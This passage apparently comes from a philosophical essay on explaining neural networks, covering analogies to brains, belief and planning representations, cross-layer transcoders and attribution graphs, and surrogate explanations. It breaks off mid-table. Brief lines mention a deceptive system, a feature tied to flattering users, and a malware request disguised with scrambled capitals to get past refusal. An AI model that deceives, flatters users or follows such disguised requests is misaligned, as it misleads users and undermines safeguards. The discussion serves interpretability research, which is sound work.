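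This answers the objection that the choice of respects is arbitrary, but it makes the score seem less useful. Weisberg accepts that scientists can reasonably disagree about weights when they have little theory to guide them, as is usually the case with large networks. For simplicity, he also weights each feature independently of the others. That doesn't suit the pizza, because having several circles matters more to it than to the clock, since inputs opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. The list of features and the experiments behind it are more informative than the final number.

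Under the one-to-one standard, the clock account fails if its central step, the point on a circle, has no counterpart in the network. The abstract account passes, but partly because it leaves out how the network combines its inputs. Supporters of the integrative standard can use the abstract account for questions about frequencies and a more detailed one for questions about errors. As in Giere's remark about water, the detailed account can explain why the abstract one works, but not the other way round.

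Even the abstract account may not extend to large networks that do similar sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 works with months, weekdays and hours. Small networks do modular addition in one step, whereas Llama first does ordinary addition in base 10 and then converts the result. To find the month eight months after October, it would compute 10 + 8 = 18 and convert 18 to 6, or June. Llama uses circular representations, as the small networks do, but it would be wrong to infer the rest of its method from theirs.

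### When one network stands in for another

Researchers outside the leading companies often have to make such inferences because they can't see inside closed networks such as GPT-4o. They use an open network as the explanatory model and hope that what they find is also true of the closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is justified for eleven language models, using yes-or-no questions about short passages.

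They compared networks at three levels. *Predictions* are how strongly a network leans towards "yes" or "no". *Attributions* are how much deleting part of the text changes that leaning. *Internal mechanisms* include where a network's attention falls and how deletions change its activations. For the median pair of networks, the table shows how much of the variation in one network's results the other's could account for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

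| Level | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Leaning towards "yes" or "no" | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Attribution | Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Internal | Average attention to each part of the text | 0.904 |
| Internal | Size of the change in activations | 0.843 |
| Internal | How closely the change lines up with "yes" or "no" | 0.201 |

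The internal comparisons cover only open networks. These networks had very similar attention patterns, but one network's attention accounted for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in another's attributions. Giving attention a large weight would therefore make the networks seem nearly the same, even though attention is a very poor guide to which sentences affect the answer.

Chlenski and colleagues found that much of the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions comes from pooling questions whose answer is "yes" with questions whose answer is "no". Two competent networks will both lean towards the correct answer, so their predictions agree strongly across the pooled questions even if their degrees of confidence are otherwise unrelated. Agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions among questions with the answer "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 among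 those with the answer "no". When both networks were right, they agreed more on attributions than on predictions. So networks that agree on an answer may differ less in their reasons than the overall figures suggest, at least at the level of sentences.

Deleting sentences shows which parts of the text a network relies on, but not how it uses them, so two networks could rely on the same sentences through very different mechanisms. An open network can still sometimes help identify which sentence matters most to another network. On the third of questions where one part of the text strongly supported the answer, the open network Qwen 2.5-14B picked out the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a simple method based on shared words and 29 per cent by chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen did so only 47 per cent of the time.

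## Whether the network runs the algorithm or only resembles it

A researcher who uses Qwen to study GPT-4o only needs the two networks to behave alike. People who explain a network with an algorithm usually claim that the network runs the algorithm, not just that it behaves as if it did. The clock account of modular addition, for example, was that the network rotates points around circles. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether to take such claims about the brain literally, and some of their arguments also apply to artificial networks.

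### Two ways to read a model of the brain

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that cells in the retina compute a function called the Laplacian of Gaussian, which helps the eye find edges. It blurs the image slightly and then compares each point with its surroundings. The comparison can find an edge even without the blurring. For example, if the brightness along a line is 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, adding the two neighbours of each of the four middle points and subtracting twice the point's own brightness gives 0, 4, −4 and 0, with the sign changing exactly at the edge.

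Chirimuuta, in *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, distinguishes two ways to read such a model. On the *literal* reading, which was Marr's, the cells perform the same kind of computation as a machine, although they consist of living tissue. On the *analogical* reading, which she defends, the cells are like the model in some way, and which way depends partly on what researchers want to know and which techniques they use. Her argument, which she develops in *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, has roughly four steps:

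1. The brain is too complicated to study without simplifying it.
2. A computational model simplifies the brain by treating it like a man-made device that takes inputs, performs mathematical operations and produces outputs. Neuroscientists can then set aside much of its biology as mere support.
3. This analogy is at best partial. Engineers separate a computer's inputs from its outputs and its software from its hardware, but nervous systems have no such clean divisions.
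4. A model's success in predicting brain data therefore doesn't show that the brain performs the model's computation.

She compares this to a simulation of the weather, which predicts storms well although nobody thinks that the atmosphere runs the program.

Chirimuuta builds on Hesse's work but departs from her view that the positive analogy consists of properties shared by the two things being compared. For example, gas molecules and billiard balls both collide, whether or not anyone compares them. Chirimuuta doesn't assume that brains and computers share any such properties "just by themselves". She thinks researchers arrive at an idealised pattern through experiments and modelling, and then apply it to both. One attraction of this view is that neuroscientists don't have to settle what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

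### Simplified and still literal

In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Sprevak agrees that computational models simplify the brain but denies that this makes them mere analogies. We say that a pocket calculator computes addition. This is an idealisation, because addition covers every pair of numbers and the calculator can handle only a limited number of digits, but the calculator is still a clear case of something that literally computes.

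Sprevak's other example is an optimising compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a machine and may reorganise it almost beyond recognition. Programmers still say that the machine runs their program. I think this example supports less than Sprevak wants, because the program can be literally true of what the machine computes without being true of how the machine computes it. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and the compiler replaces the loop with the answer, 5,050. The machine gives the right result, but it never computes the running total of 1,275 that the loop would reach halfway.

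Chirimuuta replied that we know computers literally compute because people built them to fit the formal description closely enough for it to be useful, and that evolution did not work like an engineer. Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, also objects to equating evolution with programming. The philosopher Mohan Matthen answered Chirimuuta that a brain may have no builder who can tell us how to interpret its states, but that doesn't mean no correct interpretation exists.

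In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) defends the literal reading by arguing that almost any material can implement a computer. He adds that researchers need empirical criteria for what counts as a computer, since otherwise computation would be a matter of perspective. He looks for these criteria in real machines, analogue as well as digital.

Burnston (2024) thinks Chirimuuta treats computation as too simple and fixed an idea, though his review of her book, *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, is largely admiring. Many neuroscientists now apply the word to smooth, analogue changes in the activity of whole populations of neurons, which don't need the separate stages of a digital program. Burnston also finds her inconsistent, because she says without qualification that the brain could not be a computer while holding that scientists can describe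 the brain only from within some framework.

According to *analogical computational realism*, the brain really does compute, and a philosophical theory of physical computation can establish this without relying on any particular model. The models neuroscientists build, however, are analogies. They pick out real patterns and show how the brain *could* perform a task, but the brain need not run their algorithms. Someone can therefore accept that the brain literally computes and still doubt that retinal cells compute Marr's function.

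### Networks are computers already

Chirimuuta's third step fails for artificial networks. Programmers specify a network's inputs and outputs, and the same weights give the same results on different chips, apart from rounding. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, Chirimuuta herself says that researchers can ignore what digital computers are made of, because engineers designed hardware and software to be separate. A network literally carries out the multiplications and additions that its weights specify, but this doesn't settle which higher-level algorithm, if any, the arithmetic amounts to.

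Part of her argument applies here. People built the modular-addition networks to do arithmetic, not to place numbers on circles. Unlike a compiled program, a trained network has no source code written beforehand, so researchers can't check their account of the learned algorithm against anyone's intentions. Designing the network around an algorithm doesn't remove the problem. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network's modules may match an algorithm's subroutines, but what the network computes after training also depends on its learned weights.

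Interventions can help establish which algorithm a network runs, as a designer's intentions do for a calculator. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes *interpretation*, the labels an observer gives to a system's states, from *implementation*, which depends on the effects of changing those states. Two researchers may label neuron *b* in the toy network differently, but both will see the same effect on the output when they set it to 0. Experiments can therefore settle whether an algorithm's steps affect one another as claimed, even if researchers still disagree about the labels.

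Taken literally, the clock account was wrong at one step, because the pairs of inputs filled a disc instead of lying on a circle. The network still resembles a clock in how its final scores behave, so the account holds as an analogy.

The claim that a network approximates a set of rules is weaker than the claim that it runs the algorithm, but it can also be literally true, even if no part of the network contains a rule. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a network can approximate a system of symbols and rules extremely well without reproducing it. The rules of grammar, for instance, may describe the problem a language model has learned to solve and what an ideal solution would look like, which Marr called the *computational* level of explanation, without describing the steps the model takes.

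Taking an explanatory model literally is therefore different from holding it to the one-to-one standard. A partial account can be literally true of the few steps it covers. But a perfect mapping can result merely from a flexible alignment map, so Geiger and colleagues would ask what else the algorithm predicts. For example, a system that has learned the general algorithm for Premack's task should also behave correctly on a version with shapes and arrows.

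### Beliefs, understanding and plans

When we say that a network believes something, we use a word that people developed to describe one another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we need such words for AI systems too. *Propositional interpretability* explains a system by its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. A list of active concepts would leave out too much, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may represent an order to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them. Even the whole proposition isn't enough, because a network might represent a group's failure to get loans as a fact or as a goal.

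Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods can produce only parts of such a log. In one experiment he describes, researchers used probes to detect names and countries in a network's activations and match them, which showed, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. This method finds something like beliefs but not goals. The labels researchers give to features can also mislead, because a feature that is active when a network flatters a user needn't represent flattery, just as people can be sycophantic without having the concept.

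Chalmers proposes *generalised* attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind, to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. This makes literal claims easier to defend but less informative. For example, we wouldn't infer from the thermostat's goal that it will look for another source of heat if the boiler breaks. Chalmers accepts that human psychology may be a poor guide to AI systems, but he expects any system with beliefs and desires to act, at least roughly, in ways it believes will achieve what it desires.

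Philosophers usually decide what an internal state represents by the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. One experiment shows why use in a single setting isn't enough. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", although a person who believed the tower was in Rome would have.

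Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for calling a state belief-like, each of which a network can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is usually right about things the network should know.
- *Coherence*: rewording a sentence doesn't change the verdict, and negating it reverses the verdict.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
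- *Use*: the network relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone is a weak test. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would fail in this way, because it would classify both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

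Coherence alone is also a weak test, because a representation of what is true in a world where penguins fly would be coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that current networks lack uniformity. The direction that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between positive and negative phrasings. They regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since researchers could hardly use a representation they had to find again for every subject.

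Researchers can test whether a network uses a supposed belief by changing it. Suppose a network recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend something else. This test is difficult because beliefs affect behaviour only together with goals. For example, an honest system and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things.

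Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take a similar approach to understanding, which they divide into three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and amplifying it made the network bring unrelated conversations back to the bridge.
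- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and could then read every square of the board from its activations. When they edited a square in this internal board, the network chose moves to suit the altered position.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule, as when a network that had memorised examples of modular addition learned a general method.

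The last tier doesn't depend on whether the clock account is right in every detail, because any compact method that works for new pairs of numbers would be enough.

Beckmann and Queloz describe these structures as "functionally analogous" to human understanding, but acknowledge one main difference, which is that a language model often uses many partial methods at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the last digit and the last two digits. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people look for a single simple rule because they can't hold a thousand rules of thumb in mind, so simplicity may not be essential to understanding. But a single rule also has the advantage that it still applies to new problems. Researchers could test whether the network correctly solves unfamiliar problems on which its partial methods disagree.

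| | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Beliefs carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board from activations |
| Positive | Beliefs guide action | Editing the internal board changes the moves |
| Negative | Beliefs usually survive rewording | The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower worked in only one direction |
| Negative | Understanding tends to rest on a few principles | Many partial methods work in parallel |
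| Neutral | Beliefs about any subject can combine in reasoning | Does one representation of truth serve every subject? |

To justify saying that a network literally has beliefs, researchers would have to show that an edit carries over to reworded prompts, that their method of reading the state works on topics they didn't use to develop it, and that changing the state affects the network's advice as well as its true-or-false answers. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could still refuse to call the state a belief. Chalmers regards such disputes as at least partly verbal.

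Planning is easier to establish because its definition is less strict. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began that line. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed which final word was likely, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. If planning means representing a goal in advance and using it to choose the steps towards it, the network literally planned this line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so "it plans its rhymes" would be too general.

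### Cells, evolution and the microscope

Lindsey and colleagues also borrow from biology, comparing training to evolution, features to cells and their own tools to a microscope. They warn readers not to take the comparison with cells "too literally", because the notion of a feature, unlike that of a cell, is still vague and changes with the tools.

| | Organisms | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A simple process produced intricate mechanisms that nobody designed | So did training |
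| Positive | New instruments revealed parts and their interactions | New tools revealed features and their interactions |
| Negative | Cells are well defined | Features are not |
| Negative | Structure and function depend on each other | The same weights work on different chips |
| Neutral | Cells are the building blocks of the body | Are features the basic units of computation? |

The microscope is also an imperfect comparison, because the features belong to a second network that Lindsey and colleagues trained to imitate the original, whereas a biologist looking at a cell sees part of the organism itself. Even with 30 million features, the imitation leaves errors that nobody can interpret. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

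Comparing features to cells is a way of claiming that features are the basic units of a network's computation. This claim would be more credible if different methods found the same features and if those features reproduced nearly all of the computation. Different sparse autoencoders find different features, which for now counts against the claim.

Comparing training to evolution justifies expecting complicated mechanisms that no one planned. But natural selection acts on a population whose members vary and reproduce, while training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights in a direction calculated to reduce the network's errors. To justify a more specific prediction, such as that networks will have an equivalent of the appendix, researchers would have to show that training would produce one.

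Some claims in the same paper do not depend on the analogy with biology. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues proposed that it first identifies the state and then the capital, while also using some more direct shortcuts. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This supports the literal claim that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. Some replacements had to be stronger to change the answer, all of them for places other than US states, so the step may be specific to states rather than general to any region with a capital.

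## Explanations that are deliberately inexact

Lindsey and colleagues found the "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying a second network that they knew imitated it imperfectly. Scientists often work this way. Physicists, for example, derive the pressure of a gas as if its molecules took up no room. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something through a model they know to be false and, if so, which falsehoods are harmless.

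### Leaving out, distorting and getting it wrong

An *idealisation* is a deliberate falsehood that makes an explanatory model easier to use. An *abstraction* leaves something out without saying anything false about it, and an *error* is an unintended falsehood. The usual derivation of gas pressure leaves out what the molecules are made of, which is an abstraction, and treats them as points, which is an idealisation. The old belief that electrons travel in planet-like orbits was an error.

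Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* follows the philosopher Arnon Levy in treating abstraction as a relation between two representations, one less detailed than the other, and idealisation as a relation between a model and the world. A single change can therefore be both an abstraction and an idealisation. Rounding a weight from 0.94 to 0.9, for example, removes a detail and makes the description false.

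A small inaccuracy can damage an explanation more than a large one. In the hand-built network for Premack's task, the output neuron has two weights of −0.99. If we round them to −1, the output is 0 for every input, so the network answers "yes" to everything. Changing them to −0.9 is nine times as large a change, but all 16 answers stay the same. The philosopher Michael Strevens accepts idealisations that distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. By that test, an explanation of the network's answers can legitimately use −0.9 but not −1.

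### Understanding through falsehoods

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends useful falsehoods in *True Enough* (2017). According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026), she holds that whether a representation is acceptable depends on the argument, explanation or theory it belongs to. A good idealisation also exemplifies a feature that the phenomenon has. For instance, modelling a gas as a collection of points makes it easy to see how pressure depends on the molecules' speed. Treating the molecules as points is true enough for nitrogen at room temperature and normal pressure, where van der Waals's correction for their size is less than 0.2 per cent of the volume, but not at 200 atmospheres, where the correction would be about a third of the volume.

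The main objection is that understanding, like knowledge, seems to be *factive*, meaning that it requires truth. Nobody can know that Paris is in Spain, because it isn't. If understanding is also factive, people who explain a network by a process it doesn't use fail to understand the network, however good their predictions are.

Insa Lawler replies that a falsehood can help people reach true claims without being part of what they understand. For the gas, the true claim is that molecular size hardly matters at low pressure. Collin Rice doubts that the true and false parts of a model can be separated so neatly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) proposes "bounded factivity", or truth within openly stated limits. This suits the gas, because physicists know at what pressures the idealisation fails. It helps less with a large network if nobody has yet found the limits.

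Sullivan is interested in networks that scientists use as models of the world, such as one that recognises melanoma in photographs of moles. The network has little in common with skin. It receives pictures resized to 299 by 299 pixels and finds patterns by manipulating long lists of numbers. Sullivan compares the network to a *toy model*, a very simple, heavily idealised model such as Schelling's chessboard.

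James Nguyen defends toy models with an *interpretive* account, on which a model represents something if a key translates facts about the model into true claims about that thing. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours supports the same conclusions as an ordinary one if the viewer knows how to invert it. In Schelling's model the coins always end up segregated, and the key translates this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have similar preferences is *susceptible* to segregation. People who reject this account can still say that the model gives a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes how something could come about, rather than a *how-actually* explanation, which describes how it does.

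The interpretive account has a problem similar to one with flexible alignment maps, because a complicated enough key could extract true claims from almost anything. Sullivan acknowledges that the right key may be unknown. She suggests asking where a network's idealisations fail, but leaves a full account of failure to later work. She also points out that the methods people use to explain networks are themselves idealised models. Some, for example, treat a network as linear near one input.

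### Building a replacement network

The imitation that Lindsey and colleagues studied is a *replacement network*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic builds one. The researchers keep the language model's attention layers, which move information between words, and replace its neurons with features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, so they call the result a *cross-layer transcoder*. Training adjusts the features to minimise

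Σ |ŷₗ − yₗ|² + a penalty for active features

where yₗ is the neurons' output in layer *l*, ŷₗ is the features' prediction of it, and the sum runs over all layers. A sparse autoencoder has a similar penalty but only copies activations, whereas these features have to predict what a layer does with its input.

The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token, and its normalised error was 21.7 per cent.

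A harder test runs the replacement by itself, so that errors in one layer affect the next. For an 18-layer research network, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts, a figure Barez and colleagues still give in their November 2026 survey. The test left out easy prompts by using only those where the original's prediction was correct but made with less than 80 per cent confidence, though even allowing for this, the replacement is far from a copy.

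To explain the response to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a *local* replacement network. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original run and add an *error term* to each layer, equal to the difference between the neurons' real output and the features' prediction. The local network matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because the error terms supply what the features fail to predict.

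Suppose a layer's real output is 5 and the features predict 4.6, so the error term is 0.4. An intervention in an earlier layer then lowers the real output to 3 but the features' prediction only to 4. The error term stays at 0.4, so the local network gives 4.4 instead of 3. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve around one point, where the approximation is exact at that point but may get worse further away.

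### Tracing and pruning a graph

An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement network produced its output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. Because attention is fixed, these contributions can be summed.

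Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the arrows' signs and scale the strengths of those entering each node to add up to 1. They then calculate each node's direct and indirect influence on the output. If the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature F and 0.4 from feature G, and G gets half of its input from F, then F's influence is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. By default, they keep enough nodes to account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. The table shows how different thresholds affect one graph. *Completeness* is the share of the important nodes' input that the graph explains, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

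| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group related features by hand. Pruning and grouping are abstractions, while holding attention fixed is an idealisation, because changing a feature in the real network can also change the attention patterns.

By Strevens's test, this idealisation is harmless only if attention makes no difference to the behaviour in question. Attention is crucial when the network continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the network attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Similarly, another graph doesn't show how the network identified 1945 as the right answer from a list of possible years for the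 end of the Second World War. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

Error terms can also hide the explanation. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the network's refusal. The error terms at least showed that something was missing, whereas the graph for "Aunt Sally" has no sign that anything is.

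These failures help explain why only about a quarter of the prompts gave satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues think that even in their successful cases they captured only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of the method because researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the rough size of the answer and a separate path for its last digit. The last-digit path includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

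The network needs such a step because a feature is active only when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose one feature detected every pair of digits that adds up to 5, directly from the digits. The pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four digits as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the total input from the first two pairs equals the total from the other two. If the first two pairs both pass the threshold, at least one of the others must pass it too, although neither adds up to 5. The network therefore has to recognise particular combinations first and then group those that give the same digit.

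Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original network. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the path for the rough size was mostly unaffected, as predicted, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The final 8 could be explained by the network adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the answer was 91, while adding 6 to itself would have given 92.

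Lindsey and colleagues also found the same feature active outside arithmetic, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the network predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature represents a step the network uses.

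More systematic tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original network. When the researchers made the same change in the original network and the local replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. A single arrow in the graph is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but a long chain of arrows needs to be tested separately. In the case studies, the researchers usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect, which makes the results look better.

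### Right outputs by the wrong route

A replacement network can match every layer's output without following the same steps as the original. Suppose the original converts "Dallas" to "Texas" in one layer and "Texas" to "Austin" in the next. The replacement could use two features, but a single cross-layer feature for "Dallas" could produce both outputs and incur a smaller penalty. A graph of the replacement's steps would then show "Dallas" leading straight to "Austin". If someone replaced "Texas" with "California" between the two layers, the original would answer "Sacramento", but the replacement would predict "Austin".

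The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small logical network whose workings were already known, and gives preliminary evidence of it in language models. The penalty that makes a graph easier to read can also make it less faithful. The shortcut isn't inevitable, since the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku did include the Texas step.

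*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares single-layer transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only a layer's most active neurons and adjusts their combined output with a trained linear map. The transcoders reproduced each layer's output more accurately, but the simpler replacement changed the network's final predictions less. Some of what transcoders learn therefore makes their copy of the layer's output more accurate without affecting the network's behaviour. However, transcoders often had features for specific two-word phrases, whereas single neurons almost never represented such phrases.

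Many transcoder features were near copies of single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only these correspond reliably to something in the original layer. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, some 9,800 reappeared when they repeated the training, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. But with a million features, 22,000 reappeared and fewer than half of those matched a neuron, so some features that don't match a neuron are also stable.

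Replacement also gets harder as it covers more of a network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image network performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced its late layers, but worse when they replaced all its layers for every part of the image. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for building these replacements, achieves a "replacement score" of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama network. This score can't be compared with the 50 per cent figure, because it measures how much of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through features instead of starting at error terms, not how often the two networks agree when the replacement runs by itself.

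### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

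They propose treating an explanation as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that researchers fit to the network so that it answers certain questions. Before fitting one, researchers should state

- which causal questions the surrogate has to answer, and how much each counts (μ);
- what kinds of surrogate they allow, such as circuits or linear probes (*E*); and
- how they measure a wrong answer (*D*).

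The score of a surrogate *e* is its average error,

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − *L* when the questions are swaps, the surrogates are ways of matching an algorithm to the network, and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1.

A small example shows how much depends on the questions. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit explains the network by keeping some of these neurons and holding the rest at 0. If both inputs are equally common, the circuits give these shares of wrong answers:

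| Neurons kept | Ordinary runs | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits perform perfectly on ordinary runs, and two of them tie for smallest, so choosing the smallest doesn't single one out. Only the full circuit can also be used to answer both questions about A.

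The one-to-one standard requires right answers to every question about the parts an explanatory model includes. "A only" fails this standard because B still passes on the input when A is forced to 0. A complete account would also require right answers to every question about the rest of the network. Looser standards require right answers only to some questions, so someone who wants to predict ordinary outputs can use "A only" or "B only". Adding questions can reduce the number of perfect surrogates but never increase it, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by loosening the standard.

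Méloux and colleagues think a network has no single correct explanation, but that once researchers have fixed the questions, the surrogates and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which surrogate is best. Researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they like. Méloux and colleagues can't prevent this, but they want researchers to report their choices so that others can see when it has happened. Their proposal is compatible with the view that a network really runs one particular algorithm, since anyone who believes this still needs evidence that rules out other algorithms.

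The framework is not intended for studies of what people understand, which limits its use in defending the integrative standard. A surrogate with a million parts could have no error and still not help its readers understand the network.

### Comparing an explanation with random networks

To guard against dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues recommend applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If *N* random networks give *k* scores at least as good as the real one, the *p*-value is

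*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *N*)

With 100 random networks, 3 of which do at least as well as the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if none of them does as well as the real one.

Méloux and colleagues tried this with probes on BERT, the language model in which Geiger and colleagues had looked for an algorithm. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

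BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment. A review that includes the word "terrible" is probably negative, and some of that information survives even random processing. The comparison therefore measures what training added, whereas a comparison with guessing also counts information that was already in the words.

In a third experiment, a probe predicted the location of places from a small Pythia network's activations. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. Trained layers did better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers. Training therefore added some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

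Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating random networks is a weak test. In the network with neurons A and B, the "A only" circuit might easily pass it on ordinary runs but would still be wrong about what happens when A fails.

### Weak and strong understanding

Scientists often hope that explaining a network will teach them about the world. Oh and Jin argue that this requires more than a reliable network, whose predictions match what happens, and a faithful explanation, which matches the network. Neither shows that the network reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. A faithful explanation could show that a network predicts shark attacks from ice cream sales, for example, but the sales still wouldn't cause the attacks. Making the network more reliable or the explanation more faithful wouldn't change this.

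Oh and Jin therefore reject the *strong reading* of such explanations, that they show how a phenomenon actually works. They accept a *weak reading*, that they suggest how it might work. Even the weak reading needs outside support, such as an established theory, similar findings in a system scientists already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Without that support, nobody can tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data.

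Their argument concerns what networks can teach us about the world, but it also applies to replacement networks, with the original network in the place of the world. Even if a replacement reproduces the original's activations and a graph describes the replacement faithfully, that doesn't show that the original takes the same steps. Evidence for this is much easier to get than evidence about the world, because researchers can intervene freely on the original network. The swap of Texas for California, for instance, supports a how-actually claim about one step, while untested arrows in the graph support only the weak reading.

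In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how far a faithful surrogate can be from the truth. He trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula that accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. The table shows how much of the variation in the real costs each method accounted for.

| Method | Variation in real costs |
|---|---|
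| Network | 87% |
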